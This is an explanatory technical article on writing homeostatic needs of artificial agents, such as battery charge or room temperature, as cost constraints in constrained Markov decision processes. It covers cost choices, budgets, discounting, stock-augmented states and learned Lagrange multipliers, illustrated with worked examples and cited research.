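# Homeostatic needs as constraints in constrained Markov decision processes

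## What homeostatic needs and constrained decision problems are

Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps quantities such as temperature, blood sugar and water within narrow limits while its surroundings change. Artificial agents, meaning robots or programs that choose actions in a real or simulated world, can have similar requirements. For example, an agent may need to keep a battery from going flat or overcharging, or keep a room from getting too cold or too hot. A *homeostatic need* is a requirement that an internal quantity stay near a target, where both too little and too much are bad. The quantity is called an *internal variable*, and the target is its *set point*.

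Most agents also have a task, which usually has no set point. A delivery robot, for example, always does better by delivering more parcels. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) is a mathematical way to describe an agent with both needs and a task. In a CMDP, the agent maximizes the long-run total of one quantity while keeping the long-run totals of others under fixed limits. For an agent with needs, the maximized quantity is the task reward, and the limited quantities measure how far the internal variables stray from their set points.

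### Set points, drives and the homeostatic reward

One example is an agent that collects coins in a small simulated world. Its energy ranges from 0 to 100, with a set point of 50. Every step uses one unit of energy, and each visit to a charging pad adds ten. Most of the coins lie far from the pad. An agent that never charges will soon stop moving, and one that stays on the pad will overcharge and collect nothing.

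Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. It normally takes the reward as given. To explain how animals learn to feed, drink and keep warm, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin instead derived the reward from the state of the body. They introduced the idea in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) and developed it at length in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014).

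Their starting point is the *drive*, a single number for how far the body is from where it should be. If xᵢ is the current value of internal variable i and zᵢ is its set point, the drive is

D = (Σᵢ |zᵢ − xᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where n and m are parameters that shape how quickly the drive grows. With n = m = 2 it is the ordinary straight-line distance from the set point. The reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls during that step:

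r_t = D_t − D_{t+1}

The coin collector has only one need, so we can define its drive as the gap between its energy and 50. Charging from 30 to 40 cuts the drive from 20 to 10 and earns a reward of 10. Charging from 45 to 55 earns nothing, because the gap is 5 before and after. Charging from 50 to 60 earns −10. The reward for gaining ten units of energy therefore depends on the collector's energy level before charging.

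Rewarding the *reduction* of a deviation is not obviously the same as keeping deviations small. Keramati and Gutkin proved that the two goals pick out the same behavior, provided that the agent discounts the future. Discounting means multiplying a reward that lies t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Over an endless run in which the drive stays finite, the discounted sum of their rewards works out to

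D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change the starting drive D₀, so it can raise the total only by lowering the discounted sum of later drives. This argument fails if γ equals 1, because the undiscounted rewards over a finite run add up to the starting drive minus the final one, whatever happens in between. A coin collector that goes straight from 30 to 50 then gets the same total reward as one that first drops to 5 and recovers to 50 just before the end.

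When there are several needs and n > m > 1, a growing deficit in one variable lowers the reward for repairing another. Keramati and Gutkin compare this with the way hunger suppresses other appetites in animals. The needs therefore interact through the shape of a single function, with no separate limit for each.

The theory also sets no limit for the body as a whole. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent started 30 units from its set point and never strayed more than 40 units from it over a million trials. When they ran 100,000 such agents for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units. The agents stayed within a boundary, but it resulted from the learning process, and a designer who needed a limit of 35 units would have had no way to specify it.

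The original model also kept the internal state constant whenever the agent did nothing. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, pointed out that once such an agent reaches its set point, it never needs to act again. In their continuous-time version, the internal variables drift on their own, as the coin collector's energy does, so the agent has to keep acting to hold them steady. They showed that collecting reward and minimizing deviation are still equivalent in this version.

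### What happens when the coins count

So far the coins have been worth nothing, because the homeostatic reward has no term for them. Keramati and Gutkin say that their theory covers only rewards that have a regulatory system behind them, and they leave social rewards and the appeal of novelty as an open problem. They did add a reward in one case, to model overeating. Very tasty food earned a bonus T on top of its effect on the drive, so the reward became D_t − D_{t+1} + T. Agents that started 50 units below the set point and ate ordinary food settled at the set point, while agents with access to the tasty food settled above it because they still received the bonus after the need was met.

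Coins would pull the coin collector off its set point for much the same reason. A need is fully met when its drive is zero, while the value of coins has no upper limit. Adding the two together requires an exchange rate, and the rate alone does not determine how well the need is met. Suppose the designer subtracts half a coin from the reward for each unit of energy gap at each step. A trip that brings in 12 coins then justifies up to 24 units of accumulated gap. If coins become twice as dense, the same trip brings in 24 coins and justifies up to 48 units, although nothing about the battery has changed. A designer usually knows how much deviation the battery can tolerate, but seldom knows how many coins a unit of deviation is worth. With a constraint, the designer sets the limit on deviation and the algorithm learns the exchange rate as a Lagrange multiplier, which is a weight on deviation.

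The weighted sum is nevertheless a common proposal. *Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026), a review of how artificial agents might regulate their internal states, gives each internal variable a preferred range and subtracts λ times a homeostatic cost from the task reward, where λ is a weight the designer picks. Candia-Rivera suggests that this "may ensure that task success cannot compensate" for severe internal instability. But the formula alone does not ensure this, because a large enough task reward outweighs the penalty when the weight is fixed and the cost is finite.

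### The constrained Markov decision process

The formal version starts from the ordinary *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard model of a problem for reinforcement learning. In the textbook form that *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives, an MDP has five parts:

- a set of states S;
- a set of actions A;
- transition probabilities P(s′|s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
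- a reward function r(s, a);
- a discount factor γ.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. The state of an agent with needs must therefore include its internal variables. The coin collector's state consists of its position, the layout of the coins and its energy level. If the state left out energy, the same move from the same square would sometimes end in a standstill and sometimes not, with nothing in the state to account for the difference.

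A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions: π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The *return* of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, and the score of a policy is its expected return:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The expectation averages over randomness in the world and the policy. With γ = 0.99, a coin 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a coin now.

A CMDP adds a cost function c(s, a) and a limit d. For a homeostatic need, the cost is a number of zero or more that grows with the distance of the internal variable from its set point, or from a band around it. The expected discounted cost J_C(π) has the same form as J(π), with c in place of r. The problem is then to

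maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The limit d, called the *budget*, is the largest expected deviation cost that a policy is allowed. A policy that meets this limit is *feasible*, and the best policy is the feasible one with the highest *task return*, J(π). An agent with several needs has one cost and one limit for each. Because the task return counts only coins, an agent within its budget gains nothing by moving closer to its set point unless doing so helps it collect coins. Keramati and Gutkin's agent, by contrast, always gains by reducing its drive.

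The usual reference for this problem is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, whose examples come from engineering. Its publisher, Routledge, describes a single controller with several aims, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, which minimizes one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. Altman's treatment of the finite case is based on the *occupation measure*, the discounted share of time a policy spends on each state-action pair. Expected return and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares, so choosing the best shares under a cost limit is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves reliably when the states are few enough to list.

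An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it takes the same action whenever it is in the same state, but in a CMDP the best policy may have to randomize. Suppose the coin collector makes a single choice between a rich route, with 10 coins and a deviation cost of 8, and a poor route, with 4 coins and a cost of 2, and its budget is 5. A deterministic policy has to take the poor route and gets 4 coins. A policy that takes each route with probability 1/2 has an expected return of 7 coins and an expected cost of 5, which is within the budget. It still incurs a cost of 8 on half of its runs, because the budget applies to the average cost and not to each run.

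### Which research bears on the question

Two bodies of work bear on agents that have both needs and a task, and they overlap surprisingly little.

Homeostatic reinforcement learning descends from Keramati and Gutkin, and mostly bases the reward on how far the agent's internal variables deviate from their set points. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) review the field, which now extends to deep neural networks, camera images and real robots, in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*. They count it as a strength that the approach needs no reward defined outside the agent's body. This is a limitation here, because such an agent typically has no task apart from its needs. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), for instance, the agent moves around a grid with a separate map for each resource, and its only task is to maintain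 internal variables that each fall at a constant rate.

Recent work keeps the basic design but varies the details. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), the reward is the fall in drive times a constant, and an agent may also observe its partner's internal state. ForageWorld, the simulated environment of *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), replaces the set point with a threshold and rewards the agent only while health, food, drink and energy are all above half of their maximum. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) provides theoretical support for the original reward. It studies the general problem of agents that carry a running total as part of their state, and derives from it exactly the reward that Keramati and Gutkin designed.

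The other body of work covers safe reinforcement learning and the control of buildings, batteries and vehicles. It commonly sets limits on costs and enforces them with learned multipliers. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes the CMDP as its basic model, and the costs in this field usually represent accidents or damage. Some work also applies this method to energy. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the power that a vehicle draws and learns the multiplier for that limit during training. This limit is close to a homeostatic need, but it applies to consumption, and drawing too little power doesn't violate it.

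Buildings offer clearer examples of set points, but not all of them use a multiplier. Two studies train controllers for a household with a battery and a heat pump. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) lowers the reward by the electricity bill and the squared difference between the actual and desired room temperature. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead requires temperature and battery charge to stay within limits at all times. In robotics, *Persistification of Robotic Tasks* (2019) has a similar purpose. Its robot explores indefinitely and heads toward places where it can recharge when its battery runs low, but the method uses control theory and does not learn a policy from reward.

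Other work builds the need into the rules of the environment. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) models an agent that can earn nothing more once its stock of resources reaches zero. The agent therefore has a reason to protect the stock without any cost or multiplier. This kind of need sets a lower limit on the stock but no upper limit.

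As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used a *primal-dual method* to train an agent with homeostatic needs and an open-ended task. Such a method improves the policy for the current multipliers while adjusting the multipliers by the measured violation. The closest study is *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* by Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), which trains video-game characters. Their character has to reach a goal while it avoids running out of energy 99% of the time, stays off forbidden terrain 99% of the time and looks at a marker 90% of the time. They first tried fixed penalties, but none of 343 training runs with different weights produced a policy that met all three requirements and also did well at the task. They then wrote the requirements as constraints and learned a multiplier for each. The energy requirement sets a minimum but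 no maximum, and the task ends when the character reaches its goal. Evidence about two-sided needs in open-ended tasks therefore has to come from related problems such as this one.

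## Writing a need as a cost with a budget

To write a need as a constraint, a designer must decide which quantities belong in the state, what cost to assign to a deviation, how to add up the costs over time, and how large a total to allow. Which of two agents meets the need can depend on these choices, even when all of them are sensible.

### What the state must contain

The coin collector's state must include its energy, both to make the problem Markov and to define the constraint's cost. The cost c(s, a) depends only on the state and the action, so it can't measure how far energy is from 50 if the state leaves energy out.

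Leaving the internal level out of the agent's observation does more harm when a low level also weakens the agent. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* uses the word "vulnerability" for the way the body's condition affects the agent's ability to look after that body. A collector that slows down at low energy needs more time to reach the charging pad, and it can't leave early enough if it doesn't know its energy level. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) presents a set of small grid worlds that test whether agents keep food and drink within limits, and it includes the agent's internal levels in its observation.

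If the target moves, the state must include it. In *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a house with a heat pump, a battery and an electric car. Their comfort band is wider when the house is empty, so the state includes the band's current lower and upper limits, along with the indoor temperature, the time of day and the charge of the house and car batteries. Without the limits, the state would not always determine whether a given indoor temperature incurs a cost. The state must also include the set point in what Yoshida and colleagues call the allostatic view, where the set point changes.

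### What to charge for a deviation

Let x be the internal variable, z its set point, and low and high the ends of the *tolerance band*, the range within which deviation costs nothing. Four common costs for a single step are:

- absolute: |x − z|
- squared: (x − z)²
- out-of-band: max(0, low − x) + max(0, x − high)
- yes-or-no: 1 if x is below low or above high, and 0 otherwise

For the coin collector, with a set point of 50 and a band from 40 to 60, they give these values:

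| Energy | Absolute | Squared | Out-of-band | Yes-or-no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 | 15 | 225 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 40 | 1,600 | 30 | 1 |

The absolute and squared costs are positive at an energy of 45, although nothing is wrong at that level. The collector can't avoid such costs, because it loses one unit of energy per step and gains ten at a time. If it cycles between 46 and 55, its absolute cost averages 2.5 per step. A budget for absolute deviation has to allow for this normal fluctuation, unlike a budget for out-of-band deviation.

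The squared cost penalizes large deviations more heavily than the absolute cost does. Ten steps at a distance of 1 have a total squared cost of 10, and one step at a distance of 10 has a squared cost of 100, while the absolute cost is 10 in both cases. The squared cost suits a quantity whose harm grows faster than its deviation. Pihlakas wants an even steeper increase, with weights that grow exponentially with the deviation, so that a large task reward can't easily outweigh a serious deficit. A designer can also square the distance outside the band, which keeps the cost at zero inside the band and still penalizes extremes.

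Work on energy often uses the plain out-of-band cost. Yuan and colleagues apply it to room temperature, and *Constrained Optimal Fuel Consumption of HEV* (Yan, Zhu and Wu, 2024) applies it to the battery charge of a hybrid car. Official fuel tests require the battery to end close to its starting charge, since a car could otherwise save fuel by draining it. The allowed band therefore starts at exactly 50% charge, widens over the first part of the trip and narrows to 50% again at the end.

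The yes-or-no cost counts the steps spent outside the band. Its total is easy to interpret, and the designer doesn't have to judge how much worse one level is than another. This kind of cost is common in safe reinforcement learning. For example, the simulated running robots in Tetteh and Fleming's *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) incur a cost of 1 at every step on which they exceed a speed limit. The weakness for a homeostatic need is that the cost ignores how far the level is from the band. In the last two rows of the table, an energy of 10 incurs the same cost as an energy of 65, so once the agent is outside the band, it has no direct reason to stay close to it.

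The signed deviation, x − z, distinguishes too much from too little, but it does not work as a cost because excesses and shortfalls cancel in the total. If z is 50, a collector that spends 50 steps at 80 and 50 steps at 20 has a signed total of zero and an absolute total of 3,000. With a signed cost, it could even offset a long period of starvation by overcharging first. With a non-negative cost, later steps cannot reduce the total. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* restricts costs to the range from 0 to 1 and notes that its theoretical analysis depends on their being positive.

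### One budget or two

An out-of-band cost counts one unit of deficiency the same as one unit of excess. A collector with a budget of 200 can use all of it on an empty battery. This is a problem if an empty battery stops the agent while an overfull one only ages a little faster. The designer could weight deficiency five times as heavily as excess, but this again requires a ratio that nobody may know. Two costs with separate budgets avoid the problem. For example, max(0, low − x) might have a budget of 20 and max(0, x − high) a budget of 200.

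A single budget is enough when too little and too much do similar harm. Yuan and colleagues use one cost for rooms that are too cold or too warm. They give the car's battery a separate, one-sided cost, which is the amount by which its charge falls short of the required level at departure, or zero if the charge is above that level.

The same reasoning applies between needs. Pihlakas scores the deficiency and the excess of food and drink as four separate quantities, and points out that eating does not make up for a lack of water. A single budget for the sum of all four would let an agent offset a lack of water by eating. But each extra budget adds a multiplier to learn, and the budgets may conflict. If the coin collector's band ran only from 48 to 52, one visit to the pad would take the collector from below the middle of the band to well above the top, and no policy could keep both totals very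 low.

A separate cost can also occur too rarely to learn from. In the home-energy study, the car's shortfall counts at only one step per day, which gives the learner little feedback. Yuan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty during training for being short in a window before departure. They leave it out of the reported results, so the policy is trained on a slightly different cost from the one used to evaluate it.

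### Adding the costs up over time

The next choice is how to combine the costs of single steps. The usual options are:

- the discounted sum: E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]
- the long-run average: the limit of E[c₀ + … + c_{T−1}]/T as T grows
- the episode total: E[c₀ + … + c_{H−1}] for a run of at most H steps

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes between discounted constraints, constraints on the mean, and limits that must hold at each step, which need different methods.

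The discounted sum is convenient because an algorithm can estimate future cost the same way it estimates future reward. If both have the same discount factor, it can also combine them into one weighted value. But late deviations add almost nothing to the sum. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a flat battery costs 1 per step. If a collector's battery is flat for the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run, the discounted cost is about 63. If it is flat for the last 100 steps instead, the cost is about 0.007. The collector could stay within a budget of 1 even if its battery went flat at step 459 and stayed flat forever.

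Discounting coins and costs at the same rate at least keeps their relative weight constant. The survey of constraint formulations allows different discount factors, which can give the agent an incentive to meet its needs early and neglect them later. If coins have a factor of 0.99 and deviations a factor of 0.95, the weight of a deviation relative to a coin at the same step falls by step 100 to 1.6% of its starting value.

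Discounting can also make the best policy skip a worthwhile recovery. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example with six positions in a row and a goal at the far end. The five steps to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units, with no cost after that. Staying at the start costs 1 unit per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trip costs about 11.4 in total and staying costs 10, so the best policy stays at the start. At 0.95, the trip costs about 13.1 and staying costs 20, so the best policy goes to the goal. A collector that has to run its battery lower to reach a distant pad faces a similar choice.

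Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much discounting weakens a limit on a yes-or-no cost. Without discounting, the expected number of steps outside the band is at least the probability of ever leaving it, so a budget of 0.05 guarantees that at most 5% of episodes leave the band. With discounting, they scale this budget by the average discount weight, and the guaranteed limit becomes 0.05 multiplied by the average of 1/γ^t over the episode. For 101 steps and γ = 0.99, that multiplier is about 1.72, which raises the limit from 5% to 8.6%. For 1,001 steps it is about 2,300, which raises the limit above 100% and makes the guarantee useless.

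Shrinking the discounted budget to 0.05 × γ^T, where T is the last step, fixes this. A single violation at that step adds only γ^T to the discounted cost, so the budget has to be small enough for that violation to exceed it. The smaller budget makes the constraint much stricter about early violations. Mestres and colleagues still used a discount factor below 1 in their robot experiments because it worked better in practice.

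The long-run average gives late steps full weight, but costs incurred in any finite period don't affect it. A collector that lies flat for its first 1,000 steps and behaves perfectly afterward has an average cost of zero. This is acceptable for a machine that runs for years and can survive a bad start.

An episode total weights all steps equally and suits needs with a natural period, such as a day or a trip. It works less well when episodes can end early. If a run ends when the battery is empty, a collector whose battery runs out at step 60 of 1,000 incurs no cost for the other 940 steps. Letting the battery run out may then be the easiest way to stay within the budget, although the collector gives up any remaining coins. The designer can prevent this by adding the cost that the missing steps would have incurred if the battery had stayed empty.

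Many studies mix these methods. Tetteh and Fleming examine tasks with a budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode. The algorithms learn from discounted costs, but the evaluation uses undiscounted totals. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) has the same mismatch. Its budget limits the undiscounted cost of an episode, but its critic, the network that estimates the future cost of an action, uses discounted sums, so the method converts the budget into the critic's units.

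Converting between a per-episode budget and a discounted one requires an assumption about when the cost occurs. If a cost of 25 is spread evenly over 1,000 steps, its discounted value at γ = 0.99 is about 2.5. If it all falls in the last 25 steps, at 1 per step, its discounted value is about 0.001. A discounted budget of 2.5 therefore allows a total cost of 25 per episode when the cost is spread evenly, and far more when it falls at the end.

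### Choosing the size of the budget

The budget's unit depends on the cost's unit and on how costs are added up. If the cost is in degrees and each step lasts an hour, an episode budget is in degree-hours. A daily budget of 6 then allows the temperature to be one degree too low for six hours, or six degrees too low for one hour. If the cost is instead 1 for each step on which the need is unmet and 0 otherwise, a budget of 25 per 1,000 steps allows the need to go unmet 2.5% of the time.

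The length of the period over which costs are summed also matters. Yuan and colleagues multiply a daily budget by the number of days in the run, so the limit applies to the run's total cost. A very cold day can therefore exceed the daily budget if milder days stay under it. They argue that people judge a heating controller by its worst days, and they add a limit on the probability of exceeding the total budget.

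Two agents can have the same total cost even if one lets an internal variable fall much further outside its band. Suppose the band is 4 to 8, a run lasts 100 steps, and the cost at each step is the variable's distance from the band. Agent A stays at 3.5 throughout, so its total cost is 100 × 0.5 = 50. Agent B is in the band for 87 steps, at 0 for 12 steps and at 2 for one step, so its total cost is 12 × 4 + 2 = 50. Both agents meet a budget of 50.

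Other costs rank the two agents differently:

| Cost over 100 steps | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Out-of-band | 50 | 50 |
| Squared out-of-band | 25 | 196 |
| Yes-or-no | 100 | 13 |
| Out-of-band, γ = 0.99, B's bad steps first | 31.7 | 47.2 |
| Out-of-band, γ = 0.99, B's bad steps last | 31.7 | 19.6 |

Which ranking is correct depends on what the variable represents. A may be worse if it is room temperature, because the room is never comfortable, but B is probably worse if it is food. The designer could admit A and exclude B by squaring the out-of-band distance and setting a budget of 100. The designer could also keep the original budget of 50 and add a second cost that counts the steps spent below 1, with a budget of 2. Agent A never goes that low, and B does so 12 times. The discounted rows are more troubling because their ranking depends on when B goes hungry, which may have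 nothing to do with how much harm it suffers.

The budget also applies to the average cost over episodes, as it did with the coin collector's two routes. In an example from Tetteh and Fleming, a policy meets a budget of 25 with a mean cost of 10, although one episode in ten costs 100. Changing the cost function can help with agents like B, whose bad steps fall within a single run, but it does not stop good episodes from offsetting bad ones.

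A budget can also be too small for any policy to meet. A collector that starts at 20, with a band from 40 to 60, incurs a cost on every step until it has charged at least twice, so the budget has to cover those costs. Even when some policy can meet a budget of zero, none can stay below it, which causes problems for learned multipliers.

### Targets for an accumulated total

So far, each step has had its own deviation, but some requirements concern a total at the end of a run, such as collecting exactly three apples or using about 100 units of energy in a day. An ordinary CMDP cost can't express them. Suppose an agent that needs exactly three apples is standing next to one. Taking it meets the target if the agent already has two, but exceeds the target if it has three. The position and action are the same in both cases, so any c(s, a) that depends only on them gives the same cost.

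Limiting the expected total does not help either. An agent that collects no apples in half of its runs and six in the other half averages exactly three, because the signed deviations again cancel, this time between runs. The requirement concerns the expected *distance* from three, E|G − 3|, where G is the number collected in a run. This distance is not a sum of separate costs for each step.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* solves this by adding a running total, called the *stock*, to the state. For the three-apple task without discounting, the stock starts at −3 and rises by 1 with each apple. The agent can then distinguish a situation in which it needs another apple from one in which it doesn't. In general, if k_t is the stock and r_{t+1} the amount just collected, the update is

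k_{t+1} = (k_t + r_{t+1})/γ

Dividing by γ keeps the stock comparable with the discounted amounts still to come. If G_t is the discounted total from step t onward, then k_t + G_t equals (k₀ + G₀)/γ^t. The agent can therefore pursue its original target from any point without remembering how it got there. Dividing by γ also makes an unmet target grow. With γ = 0.99, a stock of −3 becomes about −8.2 if the agent collects nothing for 100 steps.

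In this framework, homeostatic regulation means minimizing E‖k₀ + G₀‖, the expected norm of the total, with one coordinate per need and a set point of −k₀. To keep a total between two values, the agent carries two copies of the stock, one for each end of the range, and is penalized for going below the lower end or above the upper one. The method also has a one-sided version for cases in which the agent has no reason to reduce a surplus.

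The same change to the state makes the target usable in a CMDP. Without discounting, the final deviation is |k_T|, which is now a function of the last state. The designer can treat it as an ordinary cost at the last step and set a budget for its expected value.

Feedback that arrives only at the end is hard to learn from, so the designer may prefer to charge |k_{t+1}| − |k_t| at every step, which is Keramati and Gutkin's reward with the sign reversed. Without discounting, the charges add up to |k_T| − |k₀|, so earlier swings can't cancel out a final error. The budget must also fall by |k₀|. *Optimizing Return Distributions* proves a more general version of this step for rewards. An ordinary reward can replace the target if the objective is the expected value of some function of the total and that function keeps its ordering when discounting rescales the total. For infinite discounted runs,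 the proof also requires the function's slope to be bounded, which is true of absolute distance but not squared distance.

The accompanying experiments used a neural network that takes the stock as an input. In a small grid with a reward of 2 in one corner and −1 in another, a single trained agent had to reach a total reward set by its starting stock. Over 30 training runs, agents averaged 6.95 when the target was 7 and −7.87 when it was −8. Training worked only when the starting stock varied between episodes.

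In a harder test, agents had to reach a minimum total and finish in as few steps as possible. The test used a fixed weight of 50 on any shortfall instead of a learned multiplier. The agents kept the average shortfall small but were slow. When they needed a total of at least 1, they took about 11.6 steps on average, although the best policy needs at most 8.

A stock target constrains only the end of the run, so a coin collector with a target for its final charge could spend the whole day empty and recharge just before evening. A need that matters throughout the day still requires a cost at every step. The narrowing band that Yan and colleagues use for the hybrid car both limits the battery's charge during the trip and brings it back to 50% at the end. But their constraint uses a discounted sum, so a mismatch at the end of the trip, where the official tests require balance, counts for less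 than an equal mismatch earlier.

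## Learning the price of a need with a Lagrange multiplier

Once a need has a cost and a budget, the algorithm must find the policy that collects the most task return within that budget. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't do this directly because it maximizes a single number. The Lagrange multiplier, λ, solves this by serving as a price per unit of deviation cost. The algorithm adjusts λ until the expected cost matches the budget.

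### From a budget to a price

The *Lagrangian* combines the task return J(π), the expected deviation cost J_C(π) and the budget d:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

If the task return is in coins, λ is in coins per unit of deviation cost. A policy loses λ coins for each unit over the budget and gains λ coins for each unit under it.

For a policy within its budget, the smallest value L can take as λ varies is J(π), at λ = 0. L has no smallest value for a policy over its budget, because a larger λ always lowers L. The policy whose minimum L is highest is therefore the best feasible policy.

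In practice, algorithms work in the opposite order and look for the best policy for a fixed λ. The term λd is then constant, so maximizing L means maximizing the expected discounted sum of r − λc. This is an ordinary MDP with a modified reward, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can train on it.

Let D(λ) be the highest value of L at price λ. D(λ) is never lower than the best feasible return, because the best feasible policy is available at every price and its cost term never lowers L. The best price, λ*, is the one that minimizes D. The slope of D at λ is d minus the cost of the best policy at that price, so moving downhill gives the update rule

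λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where η is a learning rate. The price rises when the cost exceeds the budget and falls when the cost is below it. It stops at zero because a negative price would reward deviation.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot spends a share p of its time on upkeep and the rest on its task. Its task return is J = 10(1 − p²), its deviation cost is J_C = 4(1 − p), and its budget is 2. With no upkeep, its task return is 10 and its deviation cost is 4. If it does nothing but upkeep, both are 0.

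With multiplier λ, the robot maximizes 10(1 − p²) − λ(4(1 − p) − 2). The derivative with respect to p is −20p + 4λ, so the best share is p = λ/5, up to p = 1 at λ = 5. The cost is then 4 − 0.8λ, which equals the budget at λ* = 2.5. At λ*, the robot spends half its time on upkeep and gets a reward of 7.5.

The multiplier also measures how much return the robot would gain per unit of budget if the budget were raised slightly. Raising the budget from 2 to 2.1 lets the robot cut upkeep from 50% to 47.5% of its time, and its return rises from 7.5 to about 7.74. That is about 2.4 per unit of budget, and the rate approaches 2.5 as the increase gets smaller. A designer who thinks one unit less deviation isn't worth 2.5 coins can loosen the budget and retrain.

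If λ starts at 0 and η is 0.5, the update rule gives these values:

| Updates | λ | Share of upkeep | Cost | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 3.2 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 32% | 2.72 | 8.98 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 39% | 2.43 | 8.46 |
| 10 | 2.48 | 50% | 2.01 | 7.53 |

Every policy in the table exceeds the budget because λ starts at zero and approaches its final value from below, and it rises only when the cost is over budget. With η = 0.5, the excesses must add up to 2.5/0.5 = 5 for λ to reach 2.5.

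A higher learning rate reduces that total, but only up to a point. With η = 1.25, λ reaches 2.5 in one update. With η = 2.5, λ jumps between 0 and 5 forever, so the robot alternates between no upkeep and only upkeep. Its cost averages exactly 2, but its return averages only 5. This happens even though the robot always adopts the best policy for the current λ. A policy that lags behind λ adds further oscillations.

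Starting with a high λ instead keeps the early costs within the budget but lowers the early returns. If λ starts at 5 and η is 0.5, the first four costs are 0, 0.8, 1.28 and 1.57, and the returns are 0, 3.6, 5.4 and 6.3. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, also warns that a high initial multiplier or learning rate can lead to low reward, and that low values can lead to violations.

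The correct multiplier, λ*, also depends on the scale of the rewards. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that multiplying all rewards by a constant multiplies λ* by the same constant without changing the best policy. If the upkeep robot's task rewards were ten times as large, λ* would be 25. With η still at 0.5, the multiplier would need about 125 updates to bring the cost down to 2.01, compared with ten before. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the cost gradient by the ratio of the sizes of the reward and cost gradients. Learning curves were then nearly identical when they scaled the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10.

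A weight that suits one agent may therefore fail for another. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) trained simulated robots to keep their average motor torque below 25%. A fixed weight of 0.1 held a walking robot to 13.6%, far below the limit, but left a swimming robot at 32.8%. With learned multipliers, the two robots ended at 25.2% and 24%.

### Why a price can replace a budget

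In the upkeep example, D(λ) is 10 − 2λ + 0.4λ² for λ up to 5. Its minimum is 7.5, the same as the best feasible return. In other optimization problems, the minimum of D can be higher than the best feasible value. The difference is the *duality gap*, and when it is large, the λ that minimizes D may lead to a poor policy.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the duality gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and the problem is *strictly feasible*, meaning that some policy stays strictly below every budget. To prove this, they examined how the best attainable return changes with the budget. For example, averaging the occupation measures of the best policies for budgets of 2 and 4 gives the occupation measure of a third policy, whose return and cost are the averages of theirs. The best return for a budget of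 3 is therefore at least the average of the best returns for 2 and 4.

This means the curve of best return against budget never bends upward. At the chosen budget, a straight line can touch the curve and never pass below it, and the slope of that line is λ*. Strict feasibility ensures that the line is not vertical.

The coin collector example shows why this argument depends on randomized policies. The collector has a budget of 5 and chooses between a rich route (10 coins, cost 8) and a poor route (4 coins, cost 2). With multiplier λ, the rich route is worth 10 − 3λ and the poor route is worth 4 + 3λ. The larger of these values is smallest at λ = 1, where both equal 7, which is also the average return from taking each route half the time. Without randomizing, the collector could get only 4 coins, leaving a gap of 3.

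At λ = 1, however, both routes are equally good, so the agent cannot determine from the multiplier alone that it should split its runs evenly between them. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that, for this reason, the best policy sometimes cannot be recovered from λ*.

Neural networks can't represent every policy, so they leave a gap. Paternain and colleagues proved that this gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where ε measures how closely the network can match the action probabilities of any policy. They caution that commonly used networks often output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions, which is not enough to match every policy.

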